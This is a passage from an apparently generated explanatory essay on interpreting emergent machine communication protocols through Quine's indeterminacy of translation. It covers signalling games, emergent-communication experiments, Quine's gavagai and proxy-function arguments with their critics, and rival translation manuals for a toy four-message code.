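# Radical translation, indeterminacy and interpretive charity applied to machine protocols

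## What is a machine protocol, and what does translating one involve?

A machine protocol is a code that artificial agents develop during training, without human design, and use to exchange messages. Typically, two neural networks face a task that neither can do alone. They have a channel for signals and earn a shared reward when they succeed. Over many rounds of training, the signals come to depend on what one network observes, and the other network's actions come to depend on the signals. The study of such codes is called emergent communication. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) dates the field's deep-learning form to work from 2016 and 2017.

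People can usually see that a protocol works long before they can tell what its messages mean. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the interpretation of such messages as not extensively studied. Anyone who supervises the agents would like a translation, but it is not obvious that a code of this kind has a single correct translation into human language. The twentieth-century American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how far evidence can determine the translation of one human language into another, and much of what they argued also applies to machine protocols.

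### How a protocol arises

The simplest model is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees a state of the world and sends a message. A receiver sees only the message and acts on it. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it does not. The messages mean nothing at the start. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, notes that if one code works perfectly, any permutation of its signals works perfectly too, so that a signal's meaning depends only on which code the players happen to settle on.

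*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn 2025) explains the learning using urns. In a game with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, the sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each message. Each of the sender's urns starts with one ball per message, and each of the receiver's with one ball per act. In every round, the sender draws at random from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws at random from the urn for the message sent. Suppose the state is 0, the sender draws message 0 and the receiver draws act 0. They succeed, so the sender adds a message-0 ball to its state-0 urn and the receiver adds an act-0 ball to its message-0 urn. This raises the probability of each choice from 1/2 to 2/3. If the sender had drawn message 1 instead and the receiver had still drawn act 0, the same reward would have pushed the pair towards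 the opposite code.

Neural networks have adjustable weights instead of this model's urns, but they learn in a similar way. After a successful round, training makes the messages and responses that led to it more probable. The sender and receiver adapt to each other's current behavior rather than learning an existing language.

This process can stall. Skyrms shows that in a game with three states, the sender may use one signal for two of the states while the receiver guesses the more likely one, and neither can do better by changing alone. Trained networks get stuck too. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) had two simulated robot arms move an object together when only one could see the target. The arms succeeded in 94% of cases with a hand-written four-symbol code, but in only 56% with a learned code that had the same four symbols, which was statistically indistinguishable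 from the 49% they managed when sending nothing.

### Symbols and vectors

Messages can be discrete symbols, like letters from a fixed alphabet, or vectors, which are lists of numbers that can vary continuously. The difference affects how much of a "message" there is to translate. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that a vector passed between two networks is equivalent to another layer inside a single larger network. During training, detailed error signals flow back through it from receiver to sender. In the standard set-up with discrete symbols, error signals cannot flow back this way, so each agent learns from reward alone and the other agent is part of its environment.

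Vector channels between language models have become common. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists systems that pass averaged word embeddings, hidden states or key-value caches instead of text. (A key-value cache stores the intermediate numbers that a language model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a passage.) Passing vectors this way requires access to the insides of both models. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), the release of open-weight models has made such access routine. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) observe in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that these exchanges also leave no transcript that a person could read.

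A relayed cache is a borderline case of a machine protocol. Nobody chose what its numbers stand for, but the format may have come from a model's ordinary training on human text, with no joint reward for communicating. Boldt and Mortensen exclude codes that merely result from training on human language from their field. Relayed caches still belong here because translating them poses the same problem in a harder form. A manual can list the short strings of an alphabet because there are finitely many, but a manual for vectors has to be a general rule.

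### A sample protocol

A very small code raises most of the difficulties. The sender sees one of four objects, a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, each with probability 1/4. It sends two symbols. The first is "a" if the object is red and "b" if it is blue; the second is "x" for a circle and "y" for a square. The receiver cannot see the object and must pick it out of the four. Both earn a reward if the receiver picks correctly.

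| Object the sender sees | Message | Object the receiver picks | One possible translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ax | Red circle | "There is a red circle." |
| Red square | ay | Red square | "There is a red square." |
| Blue circle | bx | Blue circle | "There is a blue circle." |
| Blue square | by | Blue square | "There is a blue square." |

The symbol "a" raises the probabilities of a red circle and a red square from 1/4 to 1/2 each, so it carries one bit of information. The whole message "ax" raises the probability of a red circle from 1/4 to 1, so it carries two bits. Training could have produced a different pairing of messages with objects, because there are 24 ways to pair four messages with four objects one to one, and all of them would earn full reward.

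The rule just given describes the sender completely but only the outward behaviour of the receiver. Freeborn discusses a game with the same structure, in which the four states are a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit. In the standard urn model, the receiver has a separate, unconnected urn for each pair of symbols. If the second symbol is deleted, this receiver cannot use the first, even though the first, as the sender uses it, still narrows down the colour. A different receiver might respond to each symbol separately. Both receivers would pick the right object every time, so the table is equally true of both.

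The right-hand column of the table is a translation manual, a scheme that pairs every message of a code with a sentence of the translator's language. A manual is an adequate translation if it fits all the evidence the translator has admitted so far. Two adequate translations of one code are rivals if they give some message or symbol incompatible readings. Translations that differ only in wording, such as "There is a red circle" and "There is a circle, and it is red", are not rivals.

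### What a translator has to go on

Which translations fit depends on what the translator has looked at. In the simplest case, the translator has only a log of messages. Van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, applied software for discovering grammar in raw text to 27 learned codes from a game about small pictures of shapes. Messages of up to five symbols had no interesting structure. Longer messages clearly had more structure than random strings, but far less than simple human sentences. A grammar of this sort describes how messages are built, and the same messages would produce the same grammar even if the pictures had shown something else.

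A translator can do much more once the log includes the situations in which the sender sent each message and the actions that followed. Lazaridou and Baroni compare this work to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race", where nothing guarantees that the universals of human communication hold. Their survey describes an experiment in which one agent learned to tell another which of two photographs was the target. The photographs showed objects from about 500 categories, and an observer might well have translated the symbols as words for objects such as dogs and cars. Bouchacourt and Baroni then ran the game on blobs of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well as before. The symbols had probably carried comparisons between shallow visual properties of the two images. The observer's translation could have seemed adequate on the photographs, but it could not have explained the agents'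 success on the noise.

Even a rich record of situations may support more than one description. Chauhan and Bera examined a code of four symbols that a simulated aerial observer used to guide a ground vehicle towards a goal. The observer could see which of four sectors held the goal. They compared the symbols with several possible meanings. The goal's sector (with a score of 0.176) and the direction the vehicle had to steer (0.167) fitted almost equally well, and Chauhan and Bera concluded that the code mixed the two.

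A translator who controls the channel can create informative situations instead of waiting for them. In the sample protocol, the translator can leave the red circle in front of the sender, replace "ax" with "bx" in transit, and watch the receiver pick the blue circle. Such interventions distinguish a message's effects from events that merely coincide with it.

Finally, the translator has evidence that no field linguist has had about a human speaker. The translator can read every weight of both networks, record every activation, look up exactly what the training rewarded, and even run the training again. Chauhan and Bera reran the training for the vehicle task from 25 random starting points. Partners that had trained together succeeded 98% of the time, but senders and receivers from different runs succeeded only 14% of the time, so a dictionary for one run is of little use for the next. Relabelling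 the symbols should close this gap if the codes differ only by a permutation, but the best relabelling that Chauhan and Bera could construct left at least 77% of it in place. A better relabelling may exist, because they had very little data for some of the contexts in which a symbol might change its use.

### When there is anything to translate

All this assumes that the signals are messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently with some message than with a blank one. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, also counts a receiver as listening if it processes a message and then disregards it. The stricter sense is the useful one here, because if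 a message changes no behaviour, a translator can check a reading of it only against the network's internals.

Lowe and colleagues found a case where training produced signalling even though neither agent was listening. Two agents played games in which each chose an action and a table of payoffs set their rewards, which could partly conflict. Before acting, the agents took turns sending one symbol. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 actions, depending on the game, and there were slightly more symbols than actions. Signalling apparently developed when each round had new random payoffs, but not when the payoffs stayed fixed from round to round.

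The measure was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The measure is zero if the message gives no information about the action. In the smallest game, it was 0.187 for the trained agents and 0.001 for messages drawn at random. In the largest, it was 0.541 and 0.016. Plots of messages against actions also looked convincing, with one agent clearly signalling what it was about to do.

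Lowe and colleagues then changed the messages and measured the effect on the other agent's choice of action. In 89.3% of the smallest games, and in 99.9% of the largest, the measured influence lay within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect whatever. They also trained new agents under altered conditions, with these results for speaker consistency:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
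|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol in place of the real one | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, no message ever reached its addressee, yet the agents "signalled" just as much and earned practically the same rewards. The last row suggests the cause. In the normal design, one network computes both the action and the message, and to choose well it has to sort its inputs by the action they require. A message output attached to the same network reflects that sorting even if its own weights are random. With separate networks, the effect nearly disappears, though a trace remains in the middle column.

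Both agents in the experiment could see both payoff tables, so the messages carried hardly anything that the other agent could not work out for itself. This limits how far the result generalises, and Lowe and colleagues do not claim that the failure is frequent. It could still mislead a translator. A manual that translated one symbol as "I am about to take action 1" would have fitted the record of messages and actions fairly well, even though neither agent was using the code.

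Cheng and colleagues found something comparable in current language models that relay key-value caches. To test the receiver, they gave it a well-formed cache from a different example. When only the sender had the facts needed for the answer, the receiver (Qwen3-8B) was right in all 500 cases with the proper cache. With a swapped cache, it was right in fewer than 65, and in about 64% of cases its answer matched the facts in the wrong cache. On school mathematics problems, which the receiver could solve unaided, accuracy was 93.68% with either cache.

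Their result on medical examination questions shows that the formal definition of positive listening is slightly too broad for translation. Blanking the cache lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 percentage points, so by the definition it was listening. Swapping in another example's cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, well within the noise. The receiver benefited from having a cache, but which cache it had made no detectable difference. Lowe and colleagues had themselves warned that blanking a channel can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to content. There is something to translate only if the receiver's response depends on which message arrives.

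The sample protocol passes because "ax" and "bx" lead to different choices, so there is something to translate. The manual in the table accounts for everything described so far, but we haven't shown that it is the only one that does. A second manual might give some symbol an incompatible reading and account equally well for the messages, the situations, the interventions and any other evidence the translator can collect. In that case, one manual might still be true even though the evidence is too thin to show which. Or, as Quine held about human languages, there might be no further fact that makes one of them correct. Having the agents write in English would not obviously remove the problem, since they might not use the words as people do.

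## Why did Quine deny that there is one correct translation?

Quine reached this view through a thought experiment he called radical translation, described in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist must translate a language that no outsider has ever studied. With no interpreter and no related language to help, the linguist has only what happens around the speakers and how they respond to it. Quine admits that almost nobody translates under such pure conditions, because linguists can usually find a chain of go-betweens. He used the pure case because it removes everything translators borrow from one another and leaves only the evidence on which a translation ultimately rests.

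### Translating whole sentences

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, but collecting more remarks will not be enough. Suppose three native sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Because people volunteer one remark at a time, the linguist would hear each sentence on different occasions, and could not tell from the notes that the people who said "Rabbit" would also have accepted "Animal". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether the speaker agrees.

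That requires recognising agreement, and gestures are a poor guide, since a Turkish "yes" can look much like an English speaker's "no". Suppose people tend to answer "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat back what speakers have just volunteered, and if they regularly answer "Evet", it probably means "yes". The linguist can also reply to people's remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves them calmer. If the guess later leads to extraordinary trouble, the linguist drops it and starts again.

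Once the words for "yes" and "no" have been identified, Quine defines stimulus meaning, the one kind of meaning that this evidence supports directly. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the set of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the set that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of the two. A stimulation σ prompts assent to a sentence S if there is some stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent when asked S under σ′, and then assent when asked again under σ. The change of answer shows that σ made the difference. Without this condition, irrelevant stimulations would count, because a speaker might assent all day to a sentence meaning that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever was in view.

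The stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye, and other sensory input, over some short fixed period. Since they are not the rabbits themselves, a good enough dummy would prompt "Evet" just as a rabbit does.

Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match perfectly. Quine imagines a local fly that tends to appear near rabbits. A speaker who spots the fly above a movement in the grass may assent to "Gavagai?" when the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, sees no reason to. Quine thinks that no experiment can show whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or the speakers just know something about rabbits, and that even a complete history of how they learned the sentence would not settle it. The linguist accepts a close match and attributes the remaining differences to interference.

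How close a match is possible depends on the sentence. People looking at the same thing nearly always agree about "Red" and usually agree about "Rabbit". They will often disagree about "Bachelor", because the answer depends on what each of them happens to know about the man in front of them. Quine calls a sentence more observational the more nearly its stimulus meanings coincide across a community, and those that score high are observation sentences. ("Bachelor" is not a complete loss. One speaker will assent to "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" under exactly the same stimulations, so a linguist could discover that the two go together without knowing what either means.)

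Quine thinks that observation sentences largely escape indeterminacy. Whether "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning is a matter of fact that the linguist can get wrong, and further trials will tend to settle it. Quine conceded in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970) that a little indeterminacy remains, because the translator's decision about what counts as assent is itself a small hypothesis.

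A linguist can also identify some logical words by asking speakers which sentences they accept. A native expression means "not" if adding it turns short sentences that speakers accept into sentences they reject, and the reverse. An expression that joins sentences means "and" if speakers accept the compound exactly when they accept each part, and "or" if they reject the compound exactly when they reject each part. By these tests, a linguist who reports that some people believe "p and not p" has mistranslated them. Quine draws the broader maxim that, beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. He compares it with a "principle of charity" that the philosopher N. L. Wilson had proposed and that Davidson later made central to his own theory.

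"All" and "some" are harder to translate, because whether all rabbits are timid depends on which objects the word "rabbit" is true of, and assent to whole sentences does not determine which objects those are.

### Splitting sentences into words

These methods cover only a small part of a language, because most remarks have little to do with what is in view. To translate the rest, the linguist cuts sentences into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a dictionary and grammar, which assign an English sentence to each of the infinitely many sentences the speakers could produce.

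The hypotheses have to reproduce the translations of observation sentences and logical words. They should also translate sentences that speakers would accept under any stimulation into English sentences of the same kind, and pairs of sentences that each speaker treats alike into English pairs that are also treated alike. A linguist can relax these demands if the result is simple enough, and might, for example, translate an unshakable local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", which English speakers do not take for granted. Beyond these checks, the translation manual depends on the translator's sense of which parts of the two languages work alike.

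The claim that "gavagai" means "rabbit" is a hypothesis, though it hardly looks like one. Rabbits, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) and undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear still on a rabbit's head) are all present on the same occasions. Pointing does not distinguish them, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages and at some of its parts.

Asking a further question looks more promising. The linguist points to the ear, then a minute later to the foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The trouble is that the question needs a native expression for "is the same as", and the choice of that expression is another analytical hypothesis. Quine works this out for rabbits and stages, and the same method covers parts:

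| | First manual | Second manual | Third manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage | undetached rabbit part |
| The expression for sameness | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as | is a part of the same animal as |
| What the speaker's "yes" means | This is one rabbit. | These are stages of one rabbit. | These are parts of one rabbit. |

The speaker's "yes" is true on all three manuals. Counting needs a similar adjustment. On the third manual, "Are there two gavagais?" has to be about how many animals the parts belong to, or the answer would be wrong when there is only one rabbit. Articles, plurals and pronouns may need changes as well. Quine presumes that a translator could carry these adjustments through a whole language, but he doesn't do so himself.

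### The argument from below

The gavagai example became so famous that Quine felt obliged to play it down. In the 1970 paper, he points out that "Gavagai" as a complete remark has only one translation, because "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" have the same stimulus meaning and are interchangeable. The example leaves open only what the word refers to. This is the inscrutability of reference, and Quine uses the term "pressing from below" for trying to argue from it to a conclusion about the translation of sentences.

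Quine's real-life example comes from Japanese. To say "five oxen", a speaker uses a numeral, a counting word for animals and a word for cattle. If a grammarian attaches the counting word to the numeral, the last word is true of each individual ox. If the grammarian attaches it to the last word instead, that word refers to cattle in bulk, much as "cattle" does in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means "five oxen" either way.

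A proxy function produces such cases wholesale. It is a rule *f* that assigns to each object *x* an object *f(x)*, and never assigns the same object to two different ones. The translator then reinterprets everything together. A name that referred to *x* now refers to *f(x)*. A predicate is now true of *f(x)* in exactly the cases where it used to be true of *x*. If a name *n* originally referred to *a*, it follows for any predicate F that:

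"*n* is F" is true on the new reading
⇔ F, newly read, is true of *f(a)*
⇔ F, as first read, is true of *a*
⇔ "*n* is F" is true on the old reading.

Suppose *f* assigns to each physical thing the rest of the physical universe. (The universe has no remainder, so *f* assigns it to itself.) We can use *f* to reinterpret the sentence "Everest is snowy". "Everest" now refers to everything except Everest, and "is snowy" is true of whatever remains when one takes away a snowy thing. Everything except Everest is such a remainder if, and only if, Everest is snowy. The sentence therefore has the same truth conditions on both readings, although "Everest" refers to a mountain on one and to the rest of the physical universe on the other.

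The method extends to relations. "Is higher than" now holds between *f(x)* and *f(y)* whenever it held between *x* and *y*. Words such as "everything" range over the proxies, and "is the same as" needs no reinterpretation, because different objects have different proxies. The third gavagai manual needed a new expression for sameness only because one rabbit has many parts. Nelson (1997), in *Proxy functions, truth and reference*, observes that the argument can be stated exactly using the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, which starts from what names and predicates apply to.

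This argument is strong for words but much weaker for sentences, because a proxy function is designed to leave the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged. The best example Quine cites of a choice of reference that changes a sentence's truth value comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman and concerns numbers. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in several ways. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo identified each number with the set that contains only the number before it, so the only member of 5 is 4. "3 is a member of 5" is therefore true on von Neumann's translation and false on Zermelo's. Quine admits, though, that the sentence is nonsense to anyone who has not already decided to treat numbers as sets.

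Gareth Evans, a British philosopher of language, objected even to the argument about words. In "Identity and Predication" (1975) he distinguished translation from semantics. A translator needs only a scheme that gives the right result for each sentence, but a semantic theory must also explain how people who have learned a limited stock of words understand combinations they have never heard. Suppose speakers reject "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts and "white" of white things, they should accept it, because the tail is a white rabbit part. A translator could decide that "white" means "part of a white animal", but speakers also talk about white huts, and may well accept "white tail" for the same rabbit's tail. "White" would then need different rules for different nouns, and nobody could work out a new combination from the words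 alone.

One reply is to keep the meaning of "white" and change how the two words combine, so that "white gavagai" means "part of a white rabbit". A better reply is to replace rabbit parts with proxy functions, which reinterpret every word by one uniform rule and so predict the truth conditions of new combinations exactly as well as the ordinary reading does. An ally of Evans could still object that the proxy reading's success depends on the ordinary one. To find out whether "is snowy" is true of the universe minus Everest, a speaker has to look at Everest, so any explanation of what the speaker is doing will mention the mountain. That seems a good reason to prefer the ordinary reading, and Quine would accept it as a practical one. He says that when such considerations favour one scheme, there is no real issue over whether the other choices were never open or were open but less convenient.

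### The argument from above

Quine thought the real ground of indeterminacy was a different argument, about scientific theory. It begins with the claim that all possible observations together do not determine which physical theory is true. Suppose we listed every observation sentence paired with every time and place, whether or not anyone was there to look, and marked each entry true or false. On Quine's view, two theories, A and B, could agree with every entry and still contradict each other.

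Newton's physics gives a simple illustration, which is not Quine's own. In one theory, the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space, and in another it moves through absolute space at a constant velocity. Newton's laws predict the same observations in both cases.

Suppose a linguist has to translate the work of a foreign physicist. The linguist begins with observation sentences, which match up well. Theoretical sentences are harder, because nothing in view would prompt anyone to assent to a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass", Quine's example in *Word and Object*. According to Quine's holism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, most sentences have consequences for experience only together with a larger body of theory. The linguist therefore relies on analytical hypotheses, which Quine thinks are ultimately justified by little more than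 getting the observation sentences right. But A and B agree on the observation sentences, so the linguist may translate the physicist as believing A using one manual and B using another, and both manuals will fit.

Quine doesn't claim that this must happen in every case. Attributing B might require much longer and more roundabout translations than attributing A, and then the linguist would choose A because it is simpler. This would probably happen in the Newtonian illustration, because if the foreigner writes that the universe has zero velocity, a rival manual would have to translate "velocity" as "velocity relative to the drift" throughout. If neither theory fits without absurd contortions, the linguist might conclude that the foreigner holds some other theory, or no coherent one. But Quine thinks we can also imagine a tie, in which each manual is slightly awkward in different places. New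 experiments would not break the tie, because A and B predict the same results. Questioning the foreigner would not break it either, because the linguist would ask in the foreigner's language and could interpret both question and answer either way. The linguist would keep whichever manual came to mind first.

This argument applies to whole sentences, which the argument from below mostly did not. How much indeterminacy it establishes depends on how much of science one thinks the evidence leaves undecided. Someone who thinks this is true of only the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only there. Quine thinks it is true even of ordinary talk about ordinary objects, so he extends indeterminacy that far. One objection is that Quine asks the reader to imagine a tie between rival theories but doesn't produce one. Another is that he assumes matching observation sentences is practically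 all that can justify a translation of theory, which his critics deny.

### Is it only a lack of evidence?

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known objection in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968). He argued that every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists do not conclude from this that there are no facts about particles, so linguists should not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. On this view, the indeterminacy of translation is just ordinary underdetermination.

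Quine (1987), in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*, gives two arguments. The first relies on realism about nature, the view that some physical facts lie beyond all possible observation, so one of two rival theories may be true even if nobody could ever tell. Quine holds that there are no such unobservable facts about meaning, so if two translators disagree about a sentence and no behaviour of the speakers could bear on their disagreement, "there is simply no fact of the matter". The second argument does not need realism. Quine holds that even after we have chosen one complete theory of nature from all those that fit the observations, the choice between translation manuals remains open. He therefore calls indeterminacy additional to underdetermination.

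*Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) traces these answers to Quine's view of reference. For Quine, to say that a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is only to say that a manual which fits all the behaviour pairs it with our word "rabbit". If another equally good manual pairs it with something else, there is nothing further for either manual to get right. If reference were instead a hidden relation between a word and a thing, like that between a father and a child, a tie between two manuals would show only that the evidence was insufficient to decide between them.

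So the reply to Chomsky works only if meaning consists in behaviour, and many critics have attacked it at that point. Quine agrees that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism. He argues that behaviourism is optional in psychology but not in linguistics, because everyone learns a language by observing what other people say and by having their own attempts encouraged or corrected in situations that both parties can observe. He concludes that linguistic meaning includes nothing beyond what such behaviour reveals.

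M. G. Yoes sets out the complaint that this is arbitrary. Science uses many theoretical terms that nobody can define by observations alone, and Quine did more than most to persuade philosophers of that. According to the complaint, "meaning" should be allowed as another such term, justified by what it explains.

Quine's point about learning doesn't quite answer this. Even if children learn only from public behaviour, it doesn't follow that what they learn consists only of public behaviour. A child might be born disposed to take new words as names of whole objects. The child's "rabbit" would then mean rabbit partly because of how the child's mind works, even though the lessons fitted rabbit parts just as well. Quine approves of a linguist's preference for taking short words to refer to conspicuous whole objects, as long as nobody mistakes it for a law of speech behaviour. Whether human learners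 follow something like that law is an empirical question, and his argument gives no reason to think they don't.

Quine could still reply that if two speakers would say the same things in all possible circumstances, and differ only in some inner mechanism, there is no reason to call that a difference in meaning. They would understand each other perfectly and never discover it. Anyone who rejects this reply has to say what meaning is for besides mutual understanding. The question is less hypothetical for machine protocols, because an overseer can inspect the mechanism.

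George argues that Quine never managed to define assent, on which his whole method depends. Assent can't be silent agreement, because Quine needs something publicly observable. Quine once suggested identifying it with the activity of certain muscle fibres, but nobody can see those in ordinary conversation. If George is right, behaviourism may be too restrictive for Quine even to state the evidence he wanted to use.

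### Don't we know what we mean?

The American philosopher John Searle argued in "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987) that Quine's conclusion is plainly false in one's own case. Searle held that he knew he meant a rabbit by "rabbit", and not a rabbit stage. If there were no difference between meaning one and meaning the other, he argued, he couldn't understand the claim that a translator is unable to choose between them. He took this to refute the behaviourism that led to Quine's conclusion.

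Quine agrees that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Yet he holds that when his neighbour Smith says "rabbit", the word has several equally good interpretations, even if Smith speaks exactly as he does. Smith could say the same about Quine. George shows that these claims are consistent and don't require Quine to claim private access to his own meanings. Within one's own language, "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivial, and anyone who uses "rabbit" and "refers" in the normal way will accept it at once. A real question about reference arises only when someone has to map one language onto another, which includes treating one's own earlier words as if they were somebody else's.

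This clears Quine of inconsistency, but I doubt it would satisfy Searle, who thinks he knows something substantial about his own mind, not just a triviality about quotation marks. Even so, that knowledge would be of limited use to a translator. The speaker who says "Gavagai" can say just as confidently that "gavagai" refers to gavagais, and the linguist still has to translate the remark. Becoming bilingual doesn't remove the difficulty either. Quine grants that a bilingual may have a definite way of matching the two languages, somehow stored in the nerves. But he argues that another bilingual could match them differently while agreeing with the first in everything either would say within each language.

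### Has anyone built a complete rival manual?

Quine never produced a rival translation manual for whole sentences and despaired of doing so. He wrote that radical translation of even one language is a near miracle, and that nobody is going to do it twice for the same language. He was still sure that anyone who thinks about how little evidence there is will see that rival manuals must exist.

The philosopher Gerald Massey tried to do better in "The Indeterminacy of Translation: A Study in Philosophical Exegesis" (1992). He used duality, the symmetry in logic by which "and" and "or" change places when one negates everything. In a simplified version, the translator starts with an ordinary manual but translates each simple sentence as the negation of its usual translation, so that "Gavagai" becomes "There is no rabbit". The translator also exchanges "and" and "or", and treats what looked like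 assertion as denial, so that "Evet" means "no" and a speaker who volunteers a sentence is rejecting it.

A speaker might volunteer a sentence that the ordinary manual translates as "There is a rabbit and it is raining". On the new manual, the speaker is denying that either there is no rabbit or it is not raining. That denial commits the speaker to both the rabbit and the rain, so the listener learns the same thing from either manual.

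The new manual also passes Quine's own tests. It translates "Evet" as "no", so when speakers answer "Evet" to the linguist's repetition of their remarks, they are rejecting again what they rejected before. The old manual translated a word as "and" because speakers answered "Evet" to a compound formed with it exactly when they answered "Evet" to each part. Under the new manual, speakers reject the compound exactly when they reject each part, so the same word meets Quine's test for "or".

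Massey's method therefore covers a whole language without anyone having to translate it twice. It is less clear that it gives Quine what he wanted, because the change in what each sentence means exactly cancels the change in what speakers do with it. A critic can say that the two manuals describe the same conversation with the labels reversed. Quine would not count that as a decisive objection, because he thought that rival manuals conflict only when one looks at parts apart from the whole. But the method also proves more than he intended, since it gives "Gavagai" opposite translations, and he had taken observation sentences to be nearly safe from indeterminacy. One can block the method by insisting that "Evet" means "yes", but that requires an account of assent that goes beyond the tests, and George's objection then applies again.

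For human languages, then, the only complete rival manuals so far are contrived in this way. Quine's own kind of rival remains a well-argued possibility, because human languages are so large that it is hard to write one out in full. A code with four messages is small enough for someone to write out every possible manual.

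## How many translations fit a simple machine protocol?

Suppose the translator has a complete log of the sample protocol, which records every message, the object the sender saw and the object the receiver picked. If a manual could use only the four sentences in the earlier table, one per message, there would be 24 possible manuals, and the log would rule out all but one. For example, the sender never sends "ax" when it sees a blue square, so "ax" can't mean "There is a blue square."

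But English has many more than four sentences. Translators with the same log can disagree about which object a message is about, which property a symbol stands for, whether the sender is reporting or giving orders, and whether individual symbols have meanings of their own. Testing can settle only some of these disagreements.

### Which object is the message about?

Quine's proxy functions carry over to the protocol with almost no work. Imagine the four objects lying on a table, and let *f* assign to each object the one with the same shape and the other colour. Then *f*(red circle) is the blue circle, and *f*(blue circle) is the red circle. If we call *f(x)* the twin of *x*, we get a second manual:

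| Message | Ordinary manual | Colour-swap manual |
|---|---|---|
| ax | The target is a red circle. | The target's twin is a blue circle. |
| ay | The target is a red square. | The target's twin is a blue square. |
| bx | The target is a blue circle. | The target's twin is a red circle. |
| by | The target is a blue square. | The target's twin is a red square. |

The two sentences in each row are true in exactly the same cases, but the manuals are rivals because "a" means "red" in one and "blue" in the other. Making a rival manual is easier here than it was with "Everest is snowy", where the translator had to reinterpret a name. The protocol has no symbol for the target, so the translator has to supply the words "the target is", and "the target's twin is" fits the messages just as well.

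Changing the messages doesn't help the translator choose between the manuals. If the translator replaces "ax" with "bx" in transit, the receiver picks the blue circle, which is the right choice on both manuals. On the ordinary manual, "bx" means that the target is a blue circle, and on the colour-swap manual it means that the target's twin is a red circle, which also picks out the blue circle. If someone takes the blue circle off the table, the red circle has no twin, but the translator can switch to translating "ax" as "An object like the target but of the other colour would be a blue circle."

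The colour swap is one of 24 ways to pair the four objects one to one with themselves, including the one that pairs each object with itself. Each gives a manual that fits the log. Eight of these manuals translate every symbol with a single word. For example, if *f* exchanges the red square with the blue circle and leaves the other two objects alone, "a" means "circle" and "x" means "red". Across the eight manuals, "a" can mean "red", "blue", "circle" or "square", and "x" can then mean either word of the other sort. The remaining 16 manuals need more than one word for at least one symbol. If *f* exchanges only the two circles, "a" is true of the blue circle and the red square, and English has no single word for that.

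This isn't a problem for an overseer who sticks to one manual, because all 24 imply the same thing about which object the receiver will pick. But someone who mixed manuals by taking "a" to mean "blue" and also taking the message to be about the target itself would be wrong every time. The ordinary manual is the sensible one to keep, for the same practical reasons as in the Everest example.

### Red or large?

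Now suppose that every red object in training was large and every blue one small. The log can't show whether "a" means "red", "large", "red and large" or "red or large".

In a well-known example, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. This is ordinary underdetermination, like the case of the large red objects, because a photograph of a wolf on grass, or of a snowy field without a wolf, would show whether the classifier responds to wolves or snow. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) treats the example as a case of Quine's inscrutability of reference, and *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions it alongside the gavagai argument. The comparison makes the problem look harder than it is, since no photograph could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit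 parts.

For the protocol, two new objects are enough to distinguish the four readings:

| If "a" means | Sender's message for a small red circle | Sender's message for a large blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | ax | bx |
| large | bx | ax |
| red and large | bx | bx |
| red or large | ax | ax |

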